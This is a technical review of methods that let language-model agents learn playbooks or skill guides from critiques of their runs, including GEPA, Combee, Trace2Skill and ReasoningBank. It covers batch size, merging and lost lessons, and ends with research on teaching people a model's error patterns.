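Showing the reflector successes as well as failures doesn't always help. *What Should the Reflector See?* tested a GEPA-like search in which the reflector reads three examples at a time. Prompts gained an average of 8.0 points over five datasets when the reflector saw only failures, and 7.5 when it saw a mix of failures and successes. That 0.5-point difference is well within the noise, since the unchanged starting prompt scored from 36.2% to 37.6% on HotpotQA when retested. The mix did 5.4 points worse on one set of mathematics problems and 3.8 points better on following precise instructions. The successes came from other, randomly chosen questions. A correct solution to a different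 mathematics problem may do little to explain why this one failed, whereas a correctly formatted reply is a useful example for many requests.

Grouped rollouts avoid this problem by taking the success from the same task. Their 15.1-point gain on RewardBench2 with Nano came after ACE had lowered the agent's score from 67.2% to 62.7%. Vassilyev and colleagues think that rules learned from failures alone were too procedural for a task that calls for judgement. When the reflector could also read a correct ranking of the same replies, it could identify the criteria that separated good replies from bad ones.

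GEPA doesn't pair attempts at the same task, but it scored 76.5% in the same row, almost as much as the 77.8% with grouped rollouts. Part of the gain might therefore come from seeing any successes at all or, in GEPA's case, from checking each prompt on validation tasks.

Grouped rollouts also change which tasks the reflector learns from, because the system gives priority to groups with both a success and a failure. This favours tasks of medium difficulty. With three attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 75% if the agent solves the task half the time, but only 27% if it solves the task 90% or 10% of the time. Lessons from medium-difficulty tasks may be more useful whether or not the reflector sees the success. An experiment could separate the effect of task selection from the effect of seeing successes by choosing the same tasks but showing the reflector only the failed attempts.

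## Combee: what is lost when too many critiques are condensed at once

Reflective Context Learning tested batches of at most three runs. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested batches of up to 125, again with a separate critique of each run and one playbook update per batch.

The Combee paper first tests ACE with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on two financial tasks. In Formula, the model calculates figures such as net present value. In FiNER, it picks the right accounting tag for a number in a company report.

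| | Formula, batches of 1 | Formula, batches of 100 | FiNER, batches of 1 | FiNER, batches of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| Playbook entries | 264 | 21 | 246 | 11 |
| Entries with at least three "helpful" marks | 19 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

Without a playbook, the model scored 64.0% on Formula and 66.6% on FiNER, so the large batches eliminated more than half of the improvement from the playbook.

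Li and colleagues call this *context overload*. All the critiques fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so the loss didn't come from cutting off the input. Context overload also differs from the context collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which repeated rewriting gradually removes detail. Here the editing model could only add entries, so the missing lessons never got into the playbook.

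The number of editing calls explains part of the drop. Formula has 250 training questions, so one pass takes 250 calls in batches of one and three calls in batches of 100. The editing model wrote about one entry per call with batches of one and only about seven with batches of 100, even though it had up to 100 times as much to read.

Some of the loss might come from the editing model following its instructions, because the prompt favours a focused playbook over an exhaustive one and is worded for a single critique. Li and colleagues conclude that better instructions aren't enough, since their prompt already asked for specific, actionable entries. A fairer test would use a prompt written for large batches, for example one that asks for a decision on every critique.

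The low number of "helpful" marks probably makes the damage look worse than it is. No entry in the batch-100 playbook has more than two marks of either kind. An entry from the first of three batches can be used only in the other two, so if each batch adds at most one mark to an entry, no entry could reach three. The 21 entries collected ten "harmful" marks and only five "helpful" ones, which is better evidence of the damage.

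### A rounding rule that became a reminder

The entry with the most helpful marks in the longer Formula playbook gives a procedure for rounding to the nearest hundredth, which is to look at the third decimal place and round up if it is 5 or more. The entry has 16 helpful marks and 5 harmful ones. The closest entry in the batch-100 playbook is a reminder to apply whatever rounding the question specifies. It gives no procedure and has no marks.

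Whole topics also went missing. The longer playbook has entries for net present value, the current ratio and the effective annual interest rate, while the shorter one, produced with large batches, has none. Four of the shorter playbook's 21 entries still repeat nearly the same advice, to report ratios such as profit margins as percentages.

However, much of the longer playbook is of doubtful value. Only 19 of its 264 entries have three or more helpful marks, and some entries contradict each other. For a third decimal of exactly 5, there is one entry for rounding up, one for rounding to the nearest even digit, and one for rounding down. These look like attempts to fit the answer key on individual questions. Pooling should remove that kind of noise, but in this case it also removed the useful rule.

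### Condensing in two steps

Combee limits how much any one call has to condense.

1. **Duplicate and shuffle.** Combee makes a second copy of each critique and puts all the copies in random order.
2. **Condense small groups.** It splits them into about √n groups, where n is the number of critiques. A separate call turns each group into a draft update.
3. **Condense the drafts.** One more call merges the drafts into the final update.

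Splitting n critiques into √n groups balances the two steps, because each first-step call reads √n critiques and the last call reads √n drafts. The published description is unclear about whether Combee takes the square root before or after duplication, so the table shows both versions for a batch of 100.

| Design | Groups | Critiques per group | Drafts in the last call | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
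| Ordinary batching | 1 | 100 | – | 1 |
| Two steps, no duplicates | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Two steps, 200 copies, root of 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| Two steps, 200 copies, root of 200 | 14 | 14 or 15 | 14 | 15 |

Duplicating each critique gives it a second chance to be kept, usually in a different group. It also helps with lessons that depend on combining two critiques. With ten groups, two particular critiques share at least one group about 9% of the time without duplicates and about 33% of the time with them.

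A second copy raised accuracy in all four combinations of task and method that Li and colleagues tried, by 3.0 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.5 points (FiNER with ACE) to 5.4 (Formula with GEPA). Third and fourth copies mostly lowered accuracy again, perhaps because they fill the groups with repeats.

Combee sets the batch size by measuring time. It runs trial batches of several sizes and fits the time for a full pass through the training data to a curve, T = A × b^(−α), where b is the batch size. Larger batches are faster, but each extra critique saves less time than the one before. Combee stops where the saving per extra critique falls to a threshold τ, which gives

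b = (αA/τ)^(1/(α+1))

If α = 1, A = 10,000 seconds and τ = 1 second, the batch size is √10,000 = 100. The formula doesn't include accuracy. Combee relies on the two-step design and an upper limit on batch size to protect accuracy.

### Where accuracy starts to fall

The GEPA results are the most reliable because Li and colleagues repeated those experiments three times. The table gives average accuracy and the time for one pass through Formula.

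| Method | Formula | FiNER | Time on Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, batches of 5 | 85.7% | 74.4% | 56 min |
| GEPA, batches of 10 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 35 min |
| GEPA, batches of 25 | 85.5% | 75.7% | 14 min |
| GEPA, batches of 50 | 80.7% | 71.4% | 8 min |
| GEPA, batches of 80 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 7 min |
| GEPA with Combee | 85.7% | 74.8% | 8 min |

Accuracy held steady up to batches of 25 and then fell on both tasks. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points, so the decline is very unlikely to be noise. Combee avoided the decline with batches of more than 80. But ordinary batches of 25 did about as well, so on these tasks Combee saved a few minutes compared with a well-chosen batch size.

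Combee sometimes loses accuracy too. When Li and colleagues ran ACE on Formula with another model, GPT-OSS 120B, Combee scored 84.0%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary batches of ten, but took about half as long.

GEPA's developers (2026) have since built Combee's ideas into their software. With GEPA's usual batches of three, learning from 300 runs would take about 100 updates.

### A moderate batch on AppWorld

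Li and colleagues also trained ACE on 90 AppWorld tasks. The score is the average of the percentage of test tasks completed and the percentage of scenarios (sets of related tasks) completed in full.

| Method | Batch size | Playbook tokens | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | – | – | 53.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 1,578 | 86 min | 58.1 |
| ACE | 5 | 4,697 | 30 min | 63.7 |
| ACE | 10 | 2,329 | 19 min | 65.4 |
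| ACE | 20 | 954 | 10 min | 58.1 |
| ACE | 40 | 526 | 5 min | 55.7 |
| Combee | 40 | 6,887 | 7 min | 65.8 |

Here, batches of ten beat learning from one run at a time by 7.3 points. Batches of ten also did better in the repeated AppWorld runs in *Harness as a Language*. So the best batch size can be well above one, although pooling too many runs can make results worse.

Combee performed about the same as batches of ten, completing two fewer of the 168 test tasks and one more full scenario. It completed seven more tasks and nine more scenarios than ordinary batches of 40. But both comparisons use a single training run of each method, and AppWorld scores vary considerably between identical training runs, so the GEPA results are better evidence of context overload.

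On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, learning from one run at a time stayed best.

| Method | Batch size | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | – | 32.2% |
| ACE | 1 | 42.4 min | 37.9% |
| ACE | 5 | 10.2 min | 29.9% |
| ACE | 10 | 5.6 min | 33.3% |
| ACE | 30 | 2.1 min | 31.0% |
| Combee | 30 | 2.4 min | 35.6% |

The test has only 29 tasks, each attempted three times. One-at-a-time learning succeeded in 33 of the 87 attempts, Combee in 31 and the agent without a playbook in 28. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Combee clearly saved time, which is the basis for its headline claim of a 17-fold speed-up. The cost fell only from $0.24 to $0.17, because the reflector still has to write a critique of every run.

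### Why summarising first did worse

A simpler remedy would be to shorten the critiques before the editing model reads them. Li and colleagues tested a two-level version, which summarises the critiques in groups and then condenses the summaries. With ACE on Formula, this method scored 72.5%, compared with 85.5% for Combee. Elsewhere the paper gives Combee's score in this setting as 82.5%, which would still put it ten points ahead.

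Both methods condense in two steps, so the number of steps can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues attribute it to what the first step produces. In Combee's first step, the model reads full critiques and writes draft playbook entries, so it has to match each critique to the instruction it supports. A summary, by contrast, can describe what a group of critiques has in common without preserving any usable instruction. For example, "The model makes errors of precision" is a fair summary of three critiques about the third decimal place, a missing unit and the timing of a payment, but an editing model can't recover the rounding rule from it.

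*Meta-Harness* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that rewrites the code around a model. On text classification, the median accuracy of its candidate programs was 34.6% when the rewriting model received only scores, 34.9% when it also received summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had access to the full runs.

Summaries weren't always harmful, however. With batches of 50 on Formula, ordinary summarising lowered GEPA's score from 81.0% to 66.0% but raised ACE's slightly, from 74.5% to 75.5%. Picking one representative critique from each of several clusters scored 72.0% with GEPA and 69.0% with ACE. This method discards most critiques, including any unusual one that lands in a cluster with more common errors.

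### Better lessons or just more of them?

Combee's playbooks are much longer than those from ordinary large batches, so their advantage might come from length alone. To test this, Li and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, score the FiNER playbooks for coverage and specificity.

| Playbook | Coverage | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, batches of 1 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| ACE, batches of 60 | 59.6 | 90.6 |
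| ACE, batches of 125 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| Combee | 83.6 | 93.8 |

The specificity scores suggest that Combee's extra text isn't just padding. But longer playbooks naturally cover more, so the coverage scores don't separate quality from quantity. Batches of 125 also have better coverage than batches of 60, which is odd. Judging each playbook five times reduces noise from the judging, but not from the training that produced the playbook.

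A more direct test would be to cut Combee's playbook to the length of the others and measure accuracy again. The AppWorld results suggest that much of the text may be unnecessary, since batches of ten scored within half a point of Combee with a third as many tokens.

### When larger batches help

Context overload also occurs outside ACE and GEPA. In *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to revise a prompt for algebra problems. When the model read all the training examples at every step, accuracy peaked at 50 examples and then fell, although 110 fitted in the context window. Reading ten at a time from a set of 350 raised accuracy more than a point above that peak. With very small batches, the feedback was often too brief to suggest much.

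*SkillGrad* (2026) also reports the best result with a moderate batch. Four runs per update scored 72.5%, compared with 70.0% for two and 70.8% for six. The differences are small, and because the number of updates was fixed at ten, the larger batches also used more runs in total.

Other studies found that much larger batches helped. In *C-MOP* (2026), increasing the batch size from 4 examples to 128 improved performance by more than 8%, and performance then levelled off. *CROP* (2026) optimized prompts for short answers as well as correct ones. With one example at a time, the optimizer cut the instructions so far that the model stopped reasoning, and one resulting prompt included "Simply provide the final sum." Batches of 128 examples prevented this.

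The kind of lesson needed may explain the difference. A large, representative sample helps an optimizer find one general instruction, such as how much reasoning to show. Formula and FiNER require dozens of separate facts about formulas and tags, many of which come up in only a few questions. A short update can hold the general instruction but not all the facts. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, though it would also fit the results of joint answer review, where large batches helped with short messages but not with hard science questions.

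Another option is to keep all the training runs instead of condensing everything in advance. *WikiSkill* (2026) does this, and its model searches the runs and opens particular ones when it needs to diagnose a failure. This avoids putting every run in one prompt, but the model can still miss information in runs it doesn't open.

### Rare but serious errors

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Combee's last step can still lose a rare lesson. They also note that if two contradictory critiques end up in different groups, only the final call can reconcile them, and it works from drafts instead of the original critiques. They didn't measure how often either problem occurs.

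The lessons most likely to be lost probably include some of the most important ones. This is an inference, since the benchmarks in *Combee* count every error equally. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 100 and formats a date wrongly in 30. An editing model that selects recurring patterns will keep the lesson about dates, but may drop the one about deletion. Some systems explicitly instruct the model to favor recurring patterns. In *SkillOpt* (2026), for example, the prompt for merging lessons from successful runs includes the guideline that patterns seen across many runs are the most worth recording.

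Duplication helps only a little because it also copies the common critiques, so the deletion goes from appearing in one critique out of 100 to two out of 200. If each call keeps a one-off lesson half the time, independently of the other calls, the lesson has a 25% chance of surviving two steps without duplication and at most about a 37% chance with it.

Research on summaries has found similar losses. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that model-written summaries can keep the general topic while dropping essential details, and can suppress minority views. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of long legal cases and found that the best models struggled most with rare items such as settlements. Those items also tend to appear near the end of the documents, so rarity may not be the only cause.

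A benchmark could easily miss this loss. If a lesson matters for one test question in 500, losing it lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation between identical training runs. A developer who cares about rare, serious errors would need to test for them separately. It might also help to have the reflector rate the severity of each failure and add the lessons from the worst ones to the playbook without merging them, but Li and colleagues tested only methods that treat all critiques alike.

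## Trace2Skill: merging lessons from many agent runs into one guide

Combee protects lessons by limiting how many critiques each call condenses. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also merges lessons in stages, but it puts more work into diagnosing each failure and stores rare lessons separately. It produces a *skill*, a folder of written instructions for one kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. The agent gets the main document with every task and can open the folder's reference files and scripts when it needs them.

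### From runs to a guide

1. **Run.** An agent attempts each practice task once with a starting guide, and a checker marks the run as a success or a failure. The starting guide comes from either a human expert or a model's general knowledge.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate analyst reads each run and proposes edits to the starting guide, called patches. For a success, a single model call picks out what worked. For a failure, the analyst is itself an agent. It can open the files, compare them with the correct answer and test a small fix. If it can't establish the cause, Trace2Skill leaves that failure out.
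3. **Merge.** A model combines up to 32 patches at a time, then combines the results until one patch remains. Its instructions are to remove duplicates, resolve contradictions, keep unique insights, and treat an edit that recurs in many patches as evidence of a general rule.
4. **Apply.** Ordinary code rejects edits to missing files, holds back edits that overlap, and updates the guide.

The same model does the tasks, the analysis and the merging. Most experiments used two open Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion and 35 billion parameters (122B and 35B below).

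### One spreadsheet error, from run to rule

In one failed run, the agent had to delete rows within a given range of cells. It deleted rows outside the range and did not distinguish partly empty rows of data from the blank rows that many sheets use as spacing. The analyst proposed a new section for the guide, with instructions to stay within the range, check that the relevant columns were empty before deleting a row, and leave blank rows alone unless the task said otherwise.

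Another 52 patches dealt with related damage to a workbook's structure. The merge turned all 53 into one rule: copy the workbook before editing it, and delete rows from the bottom up. The order matters because each deletion moves the rows below it up by one. If a program has to delete rows 5 and 6 and starts with row 5, its second deletion removes what was originally row 7.

This rule is useful, but it wouldn't have prevented the original failure, because an agent can delete from the bottom up and still remove blank rows it should have kept. Ni and colleagues don't mention the warning about blank rows when they describe the merged rule, but they print only excerpts of the final guide, so the warning may appear elsewhere in it. A separate rule does cover checking the target range.

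Merging handled the most common error better. When a program writes a formula with the openpyxl library, the cell has no value until other software recalculates it, so a cell with a correct formula can look empty. About 55% of the 323 patches concerned this problem, and the final guide has a prominent warning to run a recalculation script after writing any formula. Rarer advice, such as how to read cell colours, went into 13 reference files. This preserves the advice without lengthening the main document, but the agent has to open the right file to see it.

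### Merging at once or editing after every run

The usual alternative is to edit the guide as runs come in. Let S₀ be the starting guide and τᵢ the i-th run. The two designs are

Sequential: Sᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁, τᵢ)

Parallel: Δᵢ = g(τᵢ, S₀) for every run, then S = f(S₀, Δ₁, …, Δ_N)

In the sequential design, the analyst of the thirtieth run reads a guide shaped by the 29 earlier runs. Suppose an early analyst attributes missing values to formulas and adds a rule about them. A later analyst may see a similar failure and conclude that the formula rule needs stronger wording, when the agent had written to the wrong sheet. If the runs had been in another order, a rule about choosing the right sheet might have been added first. In the parallel design, no analyst sees another's edits, so the order of the runs can matter only when the edits are merged.

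Ni and colleagues compared the designs on the same pool of failed runs, starting from Anthropic's published spreadsheet guide. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three random seeds. The main test has 200 tasks. The broad test has 2,529, and a task counts as solved only if every part is right.

| Guide | 122B, main test | 122B, broad test | 35B, main test | 35B, broad test | Time to write |
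|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guide | 48.3 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 3.4 | – |
| Edited after every run | 61.8 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 10.6 | 60 min |
| Edited after every four runs | 59.0 | 20.6 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 15 min |
| Merged at once | 65.8 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 3 min |

All three methods improved greatly on the starting guide, so most of the benefit came from learning from failures, whichever method was used. With the 122B model, merging beat editing after every run by 4.0 points on the main test and 2.0 on the broad one. If both methods vary equally between seeds, the 4.0-point lead is about one standard error and the 2.0-point lead is about three. With the 35B model, editing after every run led by 2.4 points on the broad test, also more than two standard errors.

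The difference in speed is much clearer. With about 70 failures, editing after every run takes about 70 steps in a row, while the parallel version needs one round of analysis and about two of merging. As with Combee, this saves waiting time more than computation.

Merging also did at least as well as sequential editing in the other two areas. On DocVQA, a set of 5,299 questions about document images, 122B scored 92.5% with the merged guide, about 91% with either sequential guide and 70.3% with no guide. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, 35B scored 88.3% with the merged guide and 83.3% with no guide. Both sequential guides lowered its score, to 81.7% when the guide was edited after every run and to 68.3% when it was edited after every four.

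These tests used a fixed pool of runs, so they measure only how early edits affect later analysis. In a working system, early edits also change what the agent does next, and so which runs the analysts get. The size of this effect varies. When *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) reordered 80 tasks, the number solved changed by one. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), reversing the order of five practice episodes changed which method ranked first.

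Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that step-by-step updating did much more harm. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve and had it write notes from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, but only about 53% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. On AlfWorld's household tasks, updating in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than one pass over the same runs. The researchers suggest that early generalisations anchor later rewrites. But the step-by-step version also rewrites the notes far more often, so some of the loss may come from the number of rewrites rather than their order.

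### One guide or a store of separate lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons without merging them. After each task, the agent's own model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and writes up to three short lessons. For a new task, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier task and puts that task's lessons in the prompt.

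On WebArena, 684 tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. Lessons from more tasks helped less. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with no lessons, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, and 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons may conflict or add noise, a problem that merging is meant to solve.

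ReasoningBank can also learn from several attempts at one task. The model compares them and writes up to five lessons, much as in Training-Free GRPO. On 187 shopping tasks, with five attempts at each and the model choosing the best one, the success rate was 55.1% when the lessons came from comparing attempts and 52.4% when they came from each attempt separately, a difference of about five tasks.

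Ni and colleagues gave ReasoningBank the same pool of runs as Trace2Skill. "Before" means with Anthropic's guide on the spreadsheet tests and with no guide on the others. The mathematics lessons came only from failures.

| Test | Model | Before | ReasoningBank | Merged guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, main test | 122B | 48.3 | 56.0 | 69.8 |
| Spreadsheets, main test | 35B | 9.7 | 20.5 | 29.7 |
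| AIME 2026 | 122B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 35B | 83.3 | 80.8 | 88.3 |
| DocVQA | 122B | 70.3 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| DocVQA | 35B | 73.2 | 89.6 | 92.0 |

The merged guide did better in every row, but its lead varied widely. On DocVQA, ReasoningBank achieved about nine tenths of the merged guide's gain. It fell furthest behind on spreadsheets, where a single task can need several rules, such as those for formulas, row deletion and checking the output.

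Trace2Skill's analyst had the advantage of being able to open files and check correct answers. That probably doesn't explain the spreadsheet gap, because merged guides based on single-call analyses of failures scored 67.0% with 122B and 30.5% with 35B. The amount of advice is a more serious confounder, since an agent with the merged guide gets every common rule, while an agent with ReasoningBank gets a few lessons from one earlier task. A control that put all the separate lessons in the prompt, unmerged, would show what merging adds. The pool also had only one run per task, so ReasoningBank couldn't compare several attempts.

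Retrieval also needs a similar earlier task. Ni and colleagues left ReasoningBank out of two tests of questions about tables because those questions were too unlike the practice tasks. A compromise is to write one guide for each type of problem. *OptSkills* (2026) does this for mathematical optimization and scored 4.0 points higher than an adapted version of Trace2Skill across five benchmarks.

### Investigating a failure or reading its log

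The third comparison replaced the investigating analyst with a single model call that read only the log of the failed run. Ni and colleagues tested this with each combination of two author models and two starting guides. The investigating analyst did better in three of the four combinations when scores were averaged over spreadsheet tasks, table questions and both user models. Its mean score was 32.3%, compared with 27.5% for the single call.

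The benefit was more consistent on spreadsheet tasks, where investigation had the higher average in all four cases. When 122B wrote a guide from a weak draft and then used it on the main spreadsheet test, it scored 49.0% with investigation and 27.2% with single calls. On the table questions, investigation had the higher average in two cases and the lower average in the other two. On one of these tests, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables called WikiTableQuestions, 122B scored 76.3% with investigation and 39.8% with single calls when it started from Anthropic's guide. When it started from the weak draft, it scored 31.6% with investigation and 47.3% with single calls.

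An audit of 33 failures suggests why investigation can help. The two kinds of analyst strongly agreed on only four and clearly disagreed on 18. When a log contained a parsing error, the single call attributed the failure to it in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the investigating analyst. In one case, the single call gave three causes for a failure even though the output file was correct. If many analysts make the same wrong guess from an eye-catching log message, the merge will treat their agreement as evidence of a general rule.

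Giving one strong model all the runs worked less well than diagnosing runs separately. Ni and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's tool for writing skills, to find common patterns in the runs and improve the guide. Across four pairings of models, its guides averaged 23.3% on the main spreadsheet test, compared with 29.0% for the unedited guide and 48.6% for Trace2Skill. The two methods also used different models and tools to write the guides, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the runs together.

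### Other models and other tasks

Guides transferred well between the two Qwen models. A guide that 35B wrote from its own failures raised 122B from 48.3% to 65.0% on the main spreadsheet test, almost matching the 65.8% from 122B's own guide. 122B's guide raised 35B from 9.7% to 36.7%, more than 35B's own guide did.

The paper's most striking gain is 57.65 points on WikiTableQuestions, where a guide written by the 35B model raised the 122B model's score from 23.7% with a weak draft guide to 81.4%. Anthropic's existing guide already scored 74.7%. The new guide raised the main spreadsheet score by only one point. Some guides lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks, and one that the 122B model built from successful runs lowered its own WikiTableQuestions score by 10 points.

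Trace2Skill also improved Anthropic's guides for other office documents. The success rate rose from 76.9% to 85.3% on extracting data from PDFs, from 72.5% to 88.8% on editing slides, and from 79.7% to 87.5% on editing Word files. The Word test has only 64 tasks, so the gain there is five more tasks completed.

*EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested Trace2Skill with six models on AlfWorld, AppWorld and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. Trace2Skill's guide beat having no guide in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but it beat the unedited starting guide in only 11. With the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, it beat the starting guide in one of six combinations. On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.5 scored 76.8% with the starting guide and 65.4% after Trace2Skill edited it. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they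 suggest that extra rules help strong models less and that bad rules can still hurt them.

### What merging loses

A patch that fixes one task can break another. When Ni and colleagues added patches to a guide one at a time, one step fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, and another fixed 26 and broke 46. Most of the broken tasks were unrelated to the failure that prompted the patch. Choosing the best patch at each step did worse than merging them all, because a patch's value depends on which patches are already in the guide.

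Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a fix works either, though it can show that a problem is common. Zhou and colleagues record the evidence behind each proposed edit, then rerun the relevant part of the task with the edit in place. On AppWorld, 69% of the evidence records that drew on several tasks led to an edit that passed this check, compared with 79% of those that drew on one task. The other two benchmarks showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

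Merging can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes group runs that have little in common, or generalise a lesson so far that it interferes with neighbouring tasks. Notes written separately for each type of task worked better than notes written from all types together. Keeping the original runs in the prompt was competitive with the methods that condensed them, although a prompt can hold only so many runs.

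The link between a rule and its evidence is also easy to lose. Trace2Skill tracks which patches contributed to each merged rule, but the printed excerpts of the guide contain no references to the runs. ReasoningBank stores the original run beside its lessons, so a developer can check where a lesson came from.

Several newer methods try to keep this information while combining lessons. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) stores each skill with a statement of when to apply it, the practice tasks it came from, and a score based on the results of those runs. *SKILL-KD* (2026) stores the reason for every edit and a link to the original runs, which the editing model can open before it changes a rule. With such a record, a model merging the row-deletion patches could check the run with the blank rows and keep the exception.

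## Teaching people a model's error patterns

A guide like Trace2Skill's changes what the model does, but a description of the same errors could also help the model's users, who otherwise have to judge it from the answers they happen to see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's successes and failures to other questions. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people misjudge where it will succeed.

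Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to correct such expectations in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm, IntegrAI, uses embeddings to find groups of questions where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. Participants then practise on an example from each group and read the group's description. The table gives accuracy in percent.

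| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI, no lesson | Person with AI, after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting traffic lights in blurred photos | 79.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| MMLU exam questions, with GPT-3.5 | 72.9 | 52.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 |

The lesson helped with the photos but not with the language model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for the step that failed.

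Teaching people a model's error patterns might fail for several reasons. Suppose a model often makes mistakes when it divides fractions. The pattern is real if the error rate stays high on new problems of this kind. "Problems with fractions" would be too broad a description, because it includes additions that the model gets right. Even a correct description doesn't help someone who doesn't notice that a question about sharing three quarters of a pizza calls for division.

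### Groups with many errors

To check that real patterns exist, Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by labels that people had already given them. In MMLU, the label is the exam subject. In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems, it is one of 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. They calculated two figures for each group:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

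error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong.

| Questions | Model | Groups that qualified | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| MMLU health subjects | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
| MMLU maths subjects | GPT-3.5 | 5 (all of them) | 100% |

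The MathCAMPS groups clearly stand out. One standard accounts for 11.2% of GPT-4o's errors but, if the standards are about equal in size, only 2% of the problems, so its error rate is more than five times the average. The MMLU maths result is much less informative. Every subject passed the threshold, so people learn only not to trust GPT-3.5 with this kind of maths.

A search through many possible groups will find some that have high error rates by chance. Choosing the labels in advance gives some protection against this. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. It shuffles yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, among the questions to see how large a difference in error rate chance can produce. It then uses held-back questions to retest the properties that showed a larger difference than that.

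JANUS was tried on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the 160 questions about linked tables were designed to need a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the rest, and this pattern passed JANUS's test. No property passed on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, although an ordinary search found groups of questions in those samples with error rates of 55% to 93%. In a separate run on LongBench v2, the difference in error rate linked to one property shrank from 36 percentage points to 5 on the held-back questions.

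These samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of that size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A pattern that fails the check may therefore still be real, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify teaching it.

### Finding the groups without labels

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automatic methods could recover the groups they had found.

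- **Direct prompting:** GPT-4o reads all the questions that the model got wrong and describes what they have in common.
- **D5:** GPT-4o compares the questions the model got wrong with those it got right.
- **IntegrAI:** the algorithm clusters questions by their embeddings. GPT-4o describes each cluster and revises the description using counterexamples.
- **Mapper graphs:** this method also starts from embeddings, but it merges overlapping clusters when that captures errors better. GPT-4o then describes the result.

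Another model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched each known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A description that scores 4 captures the main idea, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead.

| Method | MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | MMLU maths | MMLU health | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
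| D5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mapper graphs | – | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 (six tests) |

Direct prompting beat IntegrAI in five of the seven tests. But its best score was on MMLU maths, where every subject had qualified, so listing the questions' topics would be enough to score well. Direct prompting doesn't include the questions that the model got right, so it can't distinguish a common topic from a cause of errors. Its diagnoses may therefore be guesses, the same objection that applies to prompt optimizers. The ratings also don't penalize descriptions of patterns that don't exist.

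A description of a model's errors that is only nearly right can mislead people. One known group of errors was on problems that multiply or divide fractions. A description that mentioned multiplication or division with fractions and whole numbers scored 4, while one that stressed addition and subtraction scored 2. Someone taught the second description would distrust the model on the wrong problems.

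Embeddings may do badly because a model that gets one question wrong can still get a similarly worded one right. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 hard questions mainly by which of 18 models got them wrong. This left 3% of the questions outside any cluster, compared with 45% when he clustered by meaning alone. The comparison overstates his method's advantage, because all the leading models used to select the questions had got two thirds of them wrong, which gave those questions similar records. Some of his clusters also mix general-knowledge questions with programming tasks. Such a cluster may reflect a real error pattern, but a user would struggle to recognise it.

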